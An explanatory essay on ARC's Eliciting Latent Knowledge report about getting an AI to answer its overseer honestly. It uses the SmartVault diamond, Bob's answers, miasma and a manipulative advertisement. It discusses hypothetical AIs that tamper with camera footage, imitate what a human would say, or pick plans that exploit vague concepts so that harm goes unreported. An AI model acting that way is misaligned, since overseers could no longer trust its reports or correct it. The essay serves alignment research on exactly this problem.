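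Christiano had worked on the larger demand, that the overseer know everything the AI knows, in earlier writing on "informed oversight" and "universality". This demand is attractive because narrow elicitation only helps an overseer who asks the right question. The SmartVault's owner should obviously ask about the diamond, but someone reviewing the design of a factory might have the concept of a poisonous gas and never think to ask whether one of the machines will produce it. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew would not need to guess what to ask, and could reject a plan for a reason that nobody had named before.

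No overseer could keep up with a powerful AI unaided, so researchers hope to use methods that help the overseer. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In amplification, AI assistants answer the smaller questions that make up a larger one, and the person combines their answers. Both methods break a hard problem into pieces until a person can check the smallest ones directly. If this works, the overseer's understanding grows along with the AI's. Christiano and colleagues report that some optimistic researchers think such methods need to work only long enough to train weaker AIs, which would then help solve alignment before anyone had to rely on stronger ones.

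Go gives some support to this hope. In the AlphaZero discussion, Christiano said that many questions about Go would be easy to answer with a lot of computation, and that debate or amplification was a plausible approach to many of them. If one debater claims that a group of stones can't be saved, the other can name a move to save it, and they can play on until a beginner sees who is right.

He worried more about questions that cannot be settled this way. The only justification for a predictor's Bayes net may be that it fits the data. To persuade a judge that the diamond is gone, a debater would then have to show that the entire net describes reality well and that it implies the diamond is gone. It may be impossible to divide that argument into pieces small enough for a person to check.

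Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate, amplification and imitative generalisation would not solve the problem even if they had no other difficulties. They still see a use for debate. In one of their sketches, two AIs help a person find the relevant considerations, and each supports its claims about what will happen by questioning the predictor through a reporter. This would help with the factory, since a debater could bring up poisonous gas. But the person would still have to understand each question, so the debaters could leave out a danger that the person had no concept of.

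### Proofs that nobody had understood

People can sometimes be sure an AI's answer is right without following how the AI reached it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes as 372 families of related results. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

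One manuscript offers a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is very hard. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found much of the text unclear, though she has worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her.

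Moshkovitz was in a similar position to the vault's owner after the transistor attack. She knew exactly what the conjecture claimed, and the Lean check gave her good reason to believe it even though she could not yet follow the proof.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems on mathematics, points out that a proof that passes Lean's checks is trustworthy only if someone has translated the problem into Lean correctly. Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Epoch had an AI translate 18 of the statements in a set of 68 problems, and warned that errors might remain. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement, though that is much less work than reading the proof. Similarly, an overseer who relies on narrow answers must make sure that the AI takes a question to mean what they mean by it.

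The check also covers only part of the release. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone found a sign error in a proof. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that all three came from a group without Lean versions.

Mathematicians have good reasons to want an explanation even when they no longer doubt a result. Techno-Science points out that a proof that passes checking can still be unoriginal or unimportant. Passing also does not give mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said people still needed time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge, and OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences for that purpose.

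An AI's explanation of a proof may not match the proof that a computer checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, as a written paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who read the paper to learn why the Lean proof works was therefore studying a different argument. An overseer who demands an explanation from an AI runs the same risk, because the explanation is another of the AI's outputs and may not describe what the AI relied on.

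Mathematicians can accept a proof checked in Lean without trusting the model that wrote it, because Lean is a separate program that confirms each step follows from the rules. The SmartVault's owner has no equivalent, because no program can derive from rules alone whether a diamond is in a room, and the AI may have tampered with the footage. The owner has to trust the reporter, based on how its developers trained it and how it has answered questions that people could check.

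## How can an explanation be limited to what the overseer's own model predicts?

When the SmartVault's owner sees a diamond on the screen, they already explain the picture by assuming that the diamond is on its pedestal and a working camera is recording it. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say truthfully whether that explanation is right. If something else produced the picture, the AI must tell the owner so, but it doesn't have to explain how.

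They describe this as a question about causal history, the chain of causes that led to what the overseer sees. An overseer expects a particular history and needs to tell it apart from others that would have looked the same. The overseer's own model determines how much the AI must say. That model explains an observation partly through the variables it contains and attributes the rest to chance. The AI has to report the true values of those variables, but it doesn't have to explain the rest, even if it knows exactly what caused it.

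### Variables and noise

Let z be the AI's internal state, h the variables in the overseer's model, and x what the overseer observes. Then

h = f(z)

x = g(h, ε)

The first line is the translation that a direct translator applies. The second is the overseer's own account of how the observation comes about, where g gives the expected observation for given values of h, and ε is the random variation that g does not capture. Christiano and colleagues describe the idea in words, and these two lines are one simple way to write it in symbols.

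The function f discards information. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post that the ARC report superseded, describes an AI that models bacteria and an overseer who does not. The overseer has a variable for whether Alice is sick and believes that sicknesses are unpredictable. The translation f keeps the fact that Alice is sick and drops the position of every bacterium. Those positions still affect how her illness develops, but the effects look like noise to the overseer, even when the AI tracks their causes in detail.

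The post also considers a hacked camera that shows a cat in an empty room. The overseer may not know how the hack works, but their model includes the possibility that someone has hacked the camera. The AI should therefore translate its detailed account of the hack into "someone has hacked the camera" and treat the method as noise, whereas a human simulator would report a cat.

Christiano and colleagues work through a translation in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The people in this example see only how many live cells each large block contains, and they explain changes in these counts with a short list of objects. One object, D, has five live cells and moves diagonally. Another,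 an "active" region, grows and shrinks, and people believe that it emits a D on 2% of steps.

The grid is deterministic, so an AI that knows every cell in and around an active region can work out exactly when the next D will appear, even though the overseer treats the timing as random, with a probability of 2%. To answer whether there is a D at a certain place and time, the AI adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories it considers possible that contain the five-cell pattern there. If three histories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pattern appears in the first and third, the answer is 0.7. If someone asks why a D has appeared, the AI can say that the active region emitted it and attribute the timing to chance.

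The overseer's 2% estimate may be right on average and still be useless for predicting any particular step. This is a problem for defining the right translation as the one that lets the overseer's model predict well. In a discussion of ARC's report, Christiano noted that people almost never predict nearly as well as the predictor, even when the AI takes typical actions. He could not say in what sense their predictions were good, apart from some kind of calibration, meaning that events they call 2% likely happen about 2% of the time.

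### Two questions for Bob

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rule with a pair of cases. They give no probabilities, so the numbers from here on are illustrative.

Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Unknown to anyone, tiny machines in his brain influenced the electrical field in a neuron, and that is why he said it. The overseer has no variable for such machines. Their model gives each number the same probability, whatever else they believe about Bob:

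P("7" | h) = 0.1 for every value of h

The overseer therefore learns nothing about h from hearing "7", because no value of h would explain it better than another. The noise term alone accounts for it. Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as the AI's answer to why Bob said 7.

Even in an ordinary brain, chemistry that the overseer does not understand helps determine which number a person picks, and nobody expects the AI to explain that chemistry before it calls the choice random. Christiano and colleagues treat unfamiliar facts about the machines in Bob's brain the same way, though this may seem too lenient. The case depends on the overseer having no concept of such machines. If the overseer had one and asked whether Bob's brain contained any, the question would fall within the definition of narrow elicitation, and "No" would be false.

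Alice then asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time the overseer does have an explanation, which is that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. Call this K, and suppose that

P("Paris" | K) = 0.99

P("Paris" | not K) = 0.01

The answer is 99 times as likely if K is true as if K is false. An overseer who gave K a probability of 0.5 before learning the answer would give it 0.99 afterward. Because K explains the answer, the AI has to report truthfully whether K is true.

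Suppose someone has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts with a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes his neurons produce the word "Paris". Christiano and colleagues say it would be unambiguously wrong to claim that Bob gave the answer because he learnt it in school. The overseer may not know how memory works in the brain, but K still refers to a definite mechanism there, the one by which Bob usually recalls and reports facts. The overseer also expects that, with this mechanism, Bob would have said "Lyon" if his teachers had told him that Lyon was the capital. With the machine in place, he would have said "Paris" whatever they had told him.

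So the same kind of machine can be part of the noise when Bob picks a number and make the overseer's explanation false when he names a city. The machinery may be equally strange in both cases, but in the second it replaces something the overseer's model relies on.

An honest AI could report that Bob did not know the capital and said "Paris" by chance. The overseer's model gives that event a one-in-a-hundred chance, and its improbability is itself a warning. In the discussion of ARC's report, Christiano said more generally that most weird situations can still be translated, but that the translation obscures some details that matter for prediction, which then become noise, "perhaps very surprising noise". He still thought it could sometimes be unambiguous that a familiar kind of event had happened.

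An observation doesn't need explaining just because it is improbable. If Alice had asked for ten random digits, the overseer would have given Bob's exact reply a probability of one in ten billion. The reply would still be noise, because nothing else the overseer believed about Bob would have made those digits more likely. "Paris" does need explaining, because one of the overseer's explanations makes it much more likely than the others do.

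What the AI must explain therefore depends on what the overseer understands. Suppose a psychologist knows that Bob tends to repeat the last number he saw. She gives "7" a probability of 0.5 if he has just seen a 7, and about 0.06 if he has just seen another number. For her, "he had just seen a 7" helps explain the "7", so the AI must not say it if it is false. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that everyone has the same model, but they treat the human model as an informal combination of everyone's knowledge where people understand different things. That combination would include what the psychologist knows.

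### Twenty sevens in a row

This example extends one from Christiano and colleagues, who consider only a single number. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number twenty times, and he says 7 every time. If each choice is independent, the overseer's model gives this sequence a probability of 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, the same as any other sequence of twenty numbers. But the overseer can think of something that would make an unbroken run likely, such as Bob repeating his first answer to annoy Alice.

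Say the overseer initially gives this a probability of one in a million. The first 7 does not affect it, because a Bob who is going to repeat himself could start with any number. Each further 7 is certain if he is repeating himself and has a probability of 0.1 if he is not, so it multiplies the odds by ten. After n sevens, the odds in favour of repetition are roughly

10⁻⁶ × 10ⁿ⁻¹ = 10ⁿ⁻⁷

They are a million to one against after one 7, even after seven, and ten trillion to one in favour after twenty.

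If machines in Bob's brain produced the whole run, "chance" is now a false answer. The overseer's model has a variable for whether something is making Bob repeat himself, and the AI must report that something is. If the overseer asks whether Bob was trying to annoy Alice, the AI must say that he wasn't, but it still doesn't have to describe the machines. If the machines had varied their numbers enough to pass for random choices, their effect would still have counted as noise in the overseer's model, and they could still have done harm.

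### The chair at 7:05

The overseer's explanation can be false even when they observe exactly what they expected. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fundamental fields, while its overseer thinks in terms of solid, unchanging objects. The overseer asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI should answer "Yes" even if it doesn't represent the chair as a single lasting object, because the overseer's model uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the chair at 7:05.

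Now suppose that at 7:05 someone secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike. The chair looks the same because someone carefully chose a match, so it would be unambiguously wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This is true even if the person made the swap using principles that the overseer doesn't understand.

The overseer's model allows for at least three possibilities here:

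| What happened | Probability that the chair looks the same |
|---|---|
| The chair stayed where it was | 0.99 |
| Someone swapped it for a chair picked at random | 0.001 |
| Someone swapped it for a carefully chosen match | 0.99 |

Seeing the chair almost rules out a random swap, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two possibilities. The overseer chooses the first only because people rarely bother to match a stranger's chair. The AI knows which is true and has to say so, even though both fit the observation equally well.

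The reason matters because it affects what else the overseer should expect. If they had taped a note under the seat, it would still be there on the original chair, but a replacement would share only the features that someone thought to match. A fake diamond that looks real on camera might not pass a jeweller's inspection. If someone replaced the chair one small piece at a time, it would be more debatable whether it was the "same" chair, but it would still be false to say that nothing had happened to it.

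### Why the people on camera look safe

Christiano and colleagues care about this rule because of cases where much more is at stake than a chair. Suppose people have deployed a powerful AI, and the footage shows everyone safe and apparently living the life they want. An overseer has a simple story for this. The AI met people's needs and protected them, so they went on living normally, and sensors that still worked as usual recorded it. Other histories could produce the same footage, and each breaks the story at a different point:

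| Part of the usual story | How it could fail without changing the footage |
|---|---|
| The data come from the camera | Someone feeds in data from elsewhere |
| The camera responds to light | Its photodetectors fail |
| The camera points at people | It points at a moving picture of people |
| The figures on screen are human | They are automata that look human |
| They are as happy as they look | They are actors with training in looking happy |
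| Their own brains govern what they do | Tiny computers control some of their neurons |

The list is open-ended, but in every case on it, someone has had to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their normal business only if someone has tried hard to make it do so. Neurons under outside control could produce a much broader range of behaviour than usual, so the person seems normal only because someone is operating the neurons to impersonate them. Under the overseer's model, normal footage without its usual cause would be as strange a coincidence as a man answering "Paris" when he doesn't know the capital of France. This may also make it possible to check automatically whether the usual cause is at work.

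The AI didn't have to mention the machines that affected neurons in the case of Bob's 7, because they only settled a choice that the overseer already regarded as random. The tiny computers in this table also affect neurons, but they imitate behaviour that the overseer wrongly explains by the person's own thoughts and habits.

An overseer does not have to think of every entry in advance. They can ask why the person on camera looks the same as the person who was there yesterday. Ordinarily, the answer is that it is the same person, and people don't change much in a day. If someone has kidnapped that person and put a double in their place, that answer is false, whether the double is an actor, an automaton or something the overseer has never imagined. Christiano and colleagues need the AI only to make clear that this was not the ordinary case, not to describe in detail what happened instead.

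They also use the rule to decide what counts as a failure in their game between a builder and a breaker. To win a round, the breaker must show that the AI hid something that matters. The breaker would not win if the AI concealed the machines behind Bob's 7, but would win if the AI claimed that Bob remembered "Paris". They apply this test case by case and do not define it precisely. The test also doesn't provide a way to train an AI to pass it, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem rules out any guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone.

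### "By chance" and "beyond your understanding"

After an honest AI reports the transistor attack, the SmartVault's owner might ask why the false picture looks so real, but they could not follow the true answer.

Christiano and colleagues would allow the AI to say that an outcome happened by chance. The AI would mean that the outcome had a cause, but one in the part of the world that the overseer's model treats as noise. Where the overseer's model is richer, they suggest it may be better for the AI to say that something beyond the overseer's understanding caused the outcome.

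That second answer makes sense only to someone whose model allows for unknown causes. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* suggests that people's models usually do. Someone who has no idea why Alice is coughing can still believe that something is wrong with her and that it is making her cough a lot, rather than treat each cough as an unrelated event.

Bob's answer of "Paris" shows how much the wording of an explanation matters. Suppose the overseer gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01 if Bob doesn't know the capital and nothing strange is going on, and 0.5 if he doesn't know it but something unknown is influencing his answers. If the AI says Bob answered "Paris" by chance, the overseer has to accept a one-in-a-hundred coincidence. If it says that something beyond the overseer's understanding happened, the answer is no longer surprising. Both explanations tell the overseer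 that Bob did not recall the capital.

Christiano and colleagues say that the difference doesn't matter much, because they judge a method by whether it gets the basics right. That is reasonable when the overseer only has to approve or reject a plan, since the SmartVault's owner will reject one that loses the diamond whichever phrase the AI uses. The phrase could matter more for what the owner does next. An owner who hears that a plan would lose the diamond by chance might try a similar plan, whereas one who hears that the cause is unknown would have a reason to avoid similar plans.

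The AI's own probabilities would help prevent that mistake. Suppose the owner's model gives a one-in-a-thousand probability to the diamond disappearing while the picture stays normal, and the AI reports a probability of 0.95 that this will happen if the plan goes ahead. The owner can infer from the AI's confidence that the event would not be a fluke, even without knowing anything about transistors.

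## What if the overseer's concepts are vague or mistaken?

An AI can truthfully confirm or deny the overseer's explanation only if that explanation is clear enough to be true or false, as "The diamond is on its pedestal" is. But people also explain events with concepts that don't match the world well or whose boundaries nobody has settled. Christiano and colleagues discuss several such borderline cases, mainly to clarify what they want from an AI. They think researchers should mostly ignore these cases, and say that a training method may be good enough for safe use if nobody can find a clear failure.

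That policy is reasonable if border cases stay rare or harmless when an AI is choosing the plans.

### Miasma

Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to explain viruses or evaluate the overseers' theory. They may still ask it whether there was miasma at a party.

If ten guests fall ill, and the overseers can only explain why people who gather together get sick together by invoking miasma, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to answer "Yes". Something real produces this pattern, and people confidently use the word "miasma" when they see it. The AI should therefore use the word for the real cause, which here is a virus spreading among the guests.

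Now suppose that a bioterrorist looks up who was at the party and poisons them all. The overseers see ten sick guests and blame miasma again, but this time the AI should answer "No". Christiano and his co-authors say that the poisoner reproduces the pattern only "by coincidence". That may seem an odd way to describe a deliberate crime, but the overseers' theory also makes predictions about people other than the ten guests. Suppose the poisoner worked from the invitations and reached each victim at home:

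| Person | Virus at the party | Poisoner with the guest list |
|---|---|---|
| Guest who came | Probably ill | Ill |
| Guest who accepted but stayed at home | Probably well | Ill |
| Waiter who was not on the list | Probably ill | Well |

The overseers have seen only the first row. Someone who believes in miasma will also predict the other two rows correctly if a virus was responsible, but will get both wrong if the poisoner was. So "miasma" is a useful translation of "virus" even though miasma theory is false.

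It is less useful where the theory is wrong. Suppose the overseers also believe incense drives miasma away. The AI truthfully tells them that there was miasma at the party, so they burn incense and invite everyone back to the same room. They would do better to ask, "If we burn incense first, will the guests fall ill?" The AI can predict illness and the overseers know what it is, so, as with the transistor attack, they can judge the outcome without understanding the cause.

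Some questions about miasma may have no right answer. If the ten guests had all drunk from a contaminated well, they would have fallen ill because of where they were, but not because of the air. Believers who knew this might disagree about whether to call it miasma. Christiano and colleagues accept that the concept's boundaries are fuzzy here because the overseers' model is inaccurate. They would never treat a dispute about miasma as strong evidence against a training method, since working out what the AI *should* say would be a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

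### A strawberry from scratch

Suppose an overseer asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate without growing one, and the result looks right. People have never had to decide exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to answer correctly whether this is really one.

They do expect clear answers about how the object came to be there. An ordinary strawberry comes from a strawberry plant, and the overseer's model already contains that explanation. If the AI assembled the object by a process completely foreign to the overseer, it might honestly answer that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond the overseer's understanding happened. From either answer, the overseer would learn that nobody picked the object from a plant.

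The AI could also have made the plant, perhaps by building something with the correct DNA, and it would then be unclear whether the result was a strawberry plant. The overseer can ask where the plant came from. Usually, it grew from the seed of another strawberry plant. They can ask the same about that plant, and so on, until they reach one that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody doubts that this was a strawberry plant. The overseer can now tell an ordinary strawberry from one with a break in its ancestry, even without defining "strawberry".

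Christiano and colleagues contrast tracing an object's history with learning which patterns of atoms are strawberries. A classifier that learns these patterns must be right about every object an AI might build. Tracing the history relies on the overseer's concepts only where people have always used them, and on the ordinary steps by which one plant leads to the next.

The method works best when the overseer wants an ordinary object. The overseer in this example asked for a strawberry made from scratch, so when they learn that its history is strange, they learn only that the AI did as they asked. To find out whether the object is good enough, they have to ask about something else, such as whether eating it would make someone ill.

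### Replacing a diamond atom by atom

Christiano and colleagues treat replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one as a borderline case of robbery. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms. Replacing the first doesn't give the owner a different diamond, and nobody could say which replacement would.

As with the chair, the owner can instead ask why the diamond looks the same as it did years ago. The normal answer, that nothing much has happened to it, would be false, because someone put a matching atom in every gap.

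But the normal answer depends on the kind of object. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, people replace a ship's planks over the years until none of the originals is left. The ship keeps its appearance because people tend to choose new parts that resemble the old ones. This is ordinary maintenance for a wooden ship in use, and its owner would have no reason to worry about it. If a diamond in a locked vault had the same kind of history, it would mean that someone had been getting into the vault for years.

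Asking about causes therefore removes one source of vagueness but still relies on the overseer's sense of what usually happens. What usually happens to a diamond or a chair is rarely in doubt. It would be harder to say what normally makes a person change their mind over ten years, and so harder to say when an AI should report that something else changed it.

### Can a strange situation have plain answers?

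Readers questioned how far ARC could rely on plain cases. In the discussion under the report, Ramana Kumar distinguished two reasons a person might misjudge a situation. The evidence might mislead them, as when a camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, or they might be unable to understand the situation. An honest reporter clearly helps with misleading evidence, but it is less obvious what it could tell a person about a situation they cannot understand.

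Christiano replied that ambiguity belongs to particular properties, not to whole states. If the AI has filled the vault with machinery that no person could describe, the question "Is there a diamond in the vault?" may still have a clear answer, while "Is the machinery alive?" may not. An overseer who cannot understand the whole situation can still get true answers about the properties that remain clear in it.

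The report's Game of Life example includes a simple case of vague concepts. The people in that world put any pattern they can't identify into one of two catch-all categories, "active" or "stable". Christiano and colleagues compare them to someone in our world who is so confused by an object that they can make out only its size, speed and colour. Even that person has some questions that the AI could answer truthfully.

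This largely answers Kumar's concern, but it doesn't establish which properties will stay clear. Mark Xu treated that as an empirical question, and held that it is a fact about diamonds that we can usually tell what counts as having one. If so, the owner doesn't need a definition of "diamond" that covers every possible object, because the objects that would cause trouble rarely turn up. The argument is weaker for strawberries if an AI can make them from scratch, and weaker still for miasma.

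Charlie Steiner objected that these judgments depend on the human's model of the world, and that optimisation will lead to cases where this dependence matters. For example, two people may agree about every diamond they have ever seen, even though one calls any crystal with the right structure a diamond and the other only counts stones from the ground. They would disagree about a stone grown in a laboratory, but this difference never matters if nobody makes such stones.

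The vagueness of a concept can matter when an AI searches over many plans. Suppose only one plan in a million would leave something in the vault that people might or might not call a diamond. Someone picking plans at random would almost never find one, but an AI searching through a billion plans would consider about a thousand. If these plans are easier to carry out than guarding the real stone, and the overseer's questions don't rule them out, the AI may well choose one. The rarity of borderline diamonds in ordinary life is therefore poor evidence that an AI will rarely propose plans that produce them.

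Christiano's point about properties doesn't answer Steiner either. The owner chose to ask about the diamond because that property is usually clear, but the search is rewarded for finding cases where it isn't.

Christiano and colleagues give a better answer when they discuss why narrow elicitation might be enough for safety. If the world is going well, they argue, it should be obvious that people are alive, healthy and happy. Once that becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer can reject the plan without needing the AI to give the correct answer. A plan that leaves the original diamond in the vault will then get a better rating than one that leaves a doubtful diamond there, so a search for highly rated plans won't favor the doubtful one.

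For this to work, the overseer has to find out that the case is doubtful. One of ARC's ideas for training a reporter shows why this may not happen automatically. A person compares the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the answer gets a penalty of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. Christiano and colleagues suggest this so that an honest reporter isn't penalized for failing to copy people's arbitrary choices. But if either "Yes" or "No" would be defensible, a reporter gets the same score for both, so the scoring doesn't train it to warn the overseer that the question is close.

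Probabilities cause a similar problem. If a reporter gives a probability of 0.1 that the diamond will stay in the room, and it stays, the reporter was not unambiguously wrong, because unlikely things happen. ARC's remedy is to have the reporter answer questions about one world at a time, drawn at random from those the predictor considers possible. If it answers "Yes" in 900 draws out of 1,000, the overseer can take the probability to be about 0.9. However, this measures only the AI's uncertainty about what will happen. An AI could be certain of the position of every atom in the vault while people disagreed about whether the atoms made up a diamond.

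The overseer could ask directly, "If people knew all the facts, would they agree on whether this is a diamond?" This question may have a clear answer even when "Is this a diamond?" doesn't. An AI that can predict what people would say about hypothetical cases should be able to tell whether they would agree.

Steiner's objection still applies when people would agree but might be mistaken by their own later standards. In a society that believes foul-smelling air (miasma) causes disease, everyone might confidently approve a plan that makes the air smell sweet but leaves the viruses in it. Asking whether anyone would fall ill would expose the plan's flaw, because people had a clear idea of illness long before they knew about germs. Rejecting doubtful cases and asking about results therefore give a diamond considerable protection. They protect less when a concept is vague and people have nothing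 clearer to ask about instead.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, calls a more general form of this problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes it as what happens when features or concepts shift as the world changes. It often occurs when someone moves from a coarse model of the world to a finer one. One situation in the coarse model corresponds to many in the finer model, and a goal that made sense in the coarse model may not specify what to do in all of them.

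For example, a town council that believes in miasma tells its AI to keep miasma out of the town. The AI proposes releasing a harmless airborne virus that makes people immune to flu. It's unclear whether this virus counts as miasma, because it passes between people who gather together, as miasma is supposed to, but doesn't make them ill. Until now, everything the council called miasma did both, so nobody had to decide which property made something miasma.

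Let f again be the translation from the AI's internal state z to the overseer's variables h. If the council's goal is a score R(h), the AI can score a state of the world as

R(f(z))

wherever f(z) has a clear value. Narrow elicitation needs f only for those states. Model splintering concerns the rest, where someone must decide how to extend f or replace R. Christiano and colleagues say that work on splintering takes for granted a partial translation that would already be enough for their purposes. They call it "the 'other half'" of the problem of matching two ontologies, and explicitly set it aside.

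An AI that extended the translation by itself would at some point have to stop or make a choice on the council's behalf. Developers could start with a cautious reporter that says "Yes" only when it is right, use its answers to label a few cases that people can't, train a new reporter on the larger set, and repeat. If each round always settled at least one more case correctly, the process would eventually settle all of them. But the council has never used the word "miasma" in a way that decides the case of the harmless virus.

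Franklin and colleagues argue that AI alignment requires concept extrapolation, the ability to take a concept, feature or goal that people have defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. ARC hopes to postpone that work. Christiano and colleagues argue that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

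The council could manage without an extended concept of miasma, because it ultimately cares about illness. It can ask whether fewer people will fall ill if the AI releases the virus, and whether anyone will come to harm. Christiano and his co-authors also mention a harder question, whether an alien form of life has moral value. To answer it, people may need concepts they don't yet have, and it is not clear what simpler question they could ask instead. An AI that had to act on the answer now would need the kind of extrapolation that Armstrong studies, while ARC would prefer it to keep the options open until people had worked out what they thought.

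## What can go unreported, and is that safe?

ARC would leave the hardest questions about what people want to those people's later selves. However, someone could change those later selves in ways that the present overseer cannot notice, and narrow elicitation does not require an AI to report the change.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When an event has a cause that the overseer's model treats as noise, the overseer cannot tell from a narrow answer whether the event was an accident or the result of a clever plan that works for reasons the overseer does not understand. The overseer can still tell whether people are safe or whether everyone is dead and the camera only shows people who look happy. That distinction matters more, and a narrow answer provides it even if the overseer cannot follow what keeps people safe.

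### A ten-second advertisement

The most ordinary example is a conversation with a skilled manipulator, who can talk someone into a view they would not otherwise endorse even if that person eats well and stays out of danger. A more exotic example is a virus that causes almost no visible symptoms but slowly changes what its host values.

The main example in the ARC report is a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible picks it to show to one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. If the viewer looks back over those five years of thinking, they find nothing wrong with it.

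The viewer has no idea how ads affect their long-term values. If v stands for what they will value in five years, their own model gives

P(v | ad 1) = P(v | ad 2) = P(v | ad 3) = …

In this model the choice of ad explains nothing about v, just as nothing in the overseer's model explained why Bob picked 7. An AI that gives narrow answers can therefore leave the ad out.

The viewer could still ask about the result: "If I watch this, will I want to make paperclips in five years?" The AI can predict that, and a "Yes" would alarm most people. But few changes in values are so obviously bad. People also change their minds for good reasons, and someone who plans to rely on their later self's judgement can't treat every change as damage. If the AI predicted instead that the viewer would come to care much more about insects, the viewer wouldn't know whether that change would come from learning or manipulation.

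The obvious defence against hidden manipulation is for overseers to ask the AI whether anything they would disapprove of is influencing their decisions. This is a form of ambitious elicitation, and Christiano and colleagues think the methods they have explored probably could not achieve it. They accept that if there is no other defence, researchers may need to concentrate on methods that could. Much of the case for narrow answers therefore depends on finding another defence.

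### Why staying safe might be enough

An AI can guard the diamond in the SmartVault without knowing what the diamond's owner will eventually do with it, and Christiano and colleagues hope that AIs can look after people in the same way.

The comparison works fairly well for safety in the ordinary sense, which should be easy to see in a good future. It works less well for room to become wiser, which people also need. The viewer of the ad is safe by every ordinary test, but the way they form their views has gone wrong. People's idea of when a change of mind counts as growth is less clear than their ideas of hunger and injury.

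Christiano and colleagues also need a way to use answers about safety to choose between plans. The natural question, "How good are the consequences of this plan?", is far outside the scope of narrow elicitation. So they propose indirect normativity, a procedure that sets an AI's goal by describing how people would come to choose it instead of describing a good outcome.

### Handing decisions to a later self

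The procedure is a chain of delegation. In a simple world without chance, it works like this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and predicts the world that would follow from each. Most of these worlds contain people to whom the overseer could hand over decisions, usually the overseer a day later.
2. The overseer asks narrow questions about what happened to each of these people during the day. Perhaps tomorrow's overseer gets a meal if the AI locks the door tonight and misses one if it doesn't. Other things being equal, today's overseer would rather delegate to the one who ate.
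3. The person they choose, H₁, then chooses H₂ from the same set of worlds. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict what H₁ would say.
4. H₂ chooses H₃, and the chain continues for a long time.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

If H₀ is today's overseer and Uₙ(p) is how far Hₙ would trust person p to decide, the rule is

Hₙ₊₁ = the person p with the highest Uₙ(p)

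Each choice requires a judgement about only a short stretch of time. H₀ doesn't need an opinion about the moral value of an alien form of life, because someone much later in the chain may have acquired the concepts to form one. By default, the overseer delegates to a near-future version of themselves, but they may choose someone else if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely.

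Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that this proposal needs:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AIs to attend to the basics, by today's moral standards, and otherwise mostly wait until later generations have worked out what is good. Attending to the basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources.
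- The AI can reason about what people want and will say, at least as well as the report itself does.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow the same sort of reasoning.

The first two assumptions are close to what Christiano elsewhere calls "strategy stealing", the idea that an AI working for people can use whatever strategies a hostile AI would use to gain influence. People could then wait without losing control of the future to AIs that don't wait. The report states these assumptions without arguing for them in detail.

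It does argue that the AI's task is feasible. No AI could predict in detail what people will want in the far future, but this one mostly doesn't have to. It has to keep people safe, acquire resources useful for many purposes, and put them at people's disposal later. A hostile AI planning over the same period would have to reason about future copies of itself, which would gather resources for still later copies. If it can do that, an equally capable AI should be able to reason in the same way about a chain of people. It would only also have to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change from one day to the next. Christiano and colleagues call this a hope, and it is a reasonable one as long as people's wishes about how they change are easy to understand, which they are not in the case of the advertisement.

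A long chain also gives errors many chances to enter. For illustration, suppose that one handover in 10,000 goes badly wrong and that people delegate once a day. Over ten years, or 3,650 handovers, the chance of at least one bad one is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31

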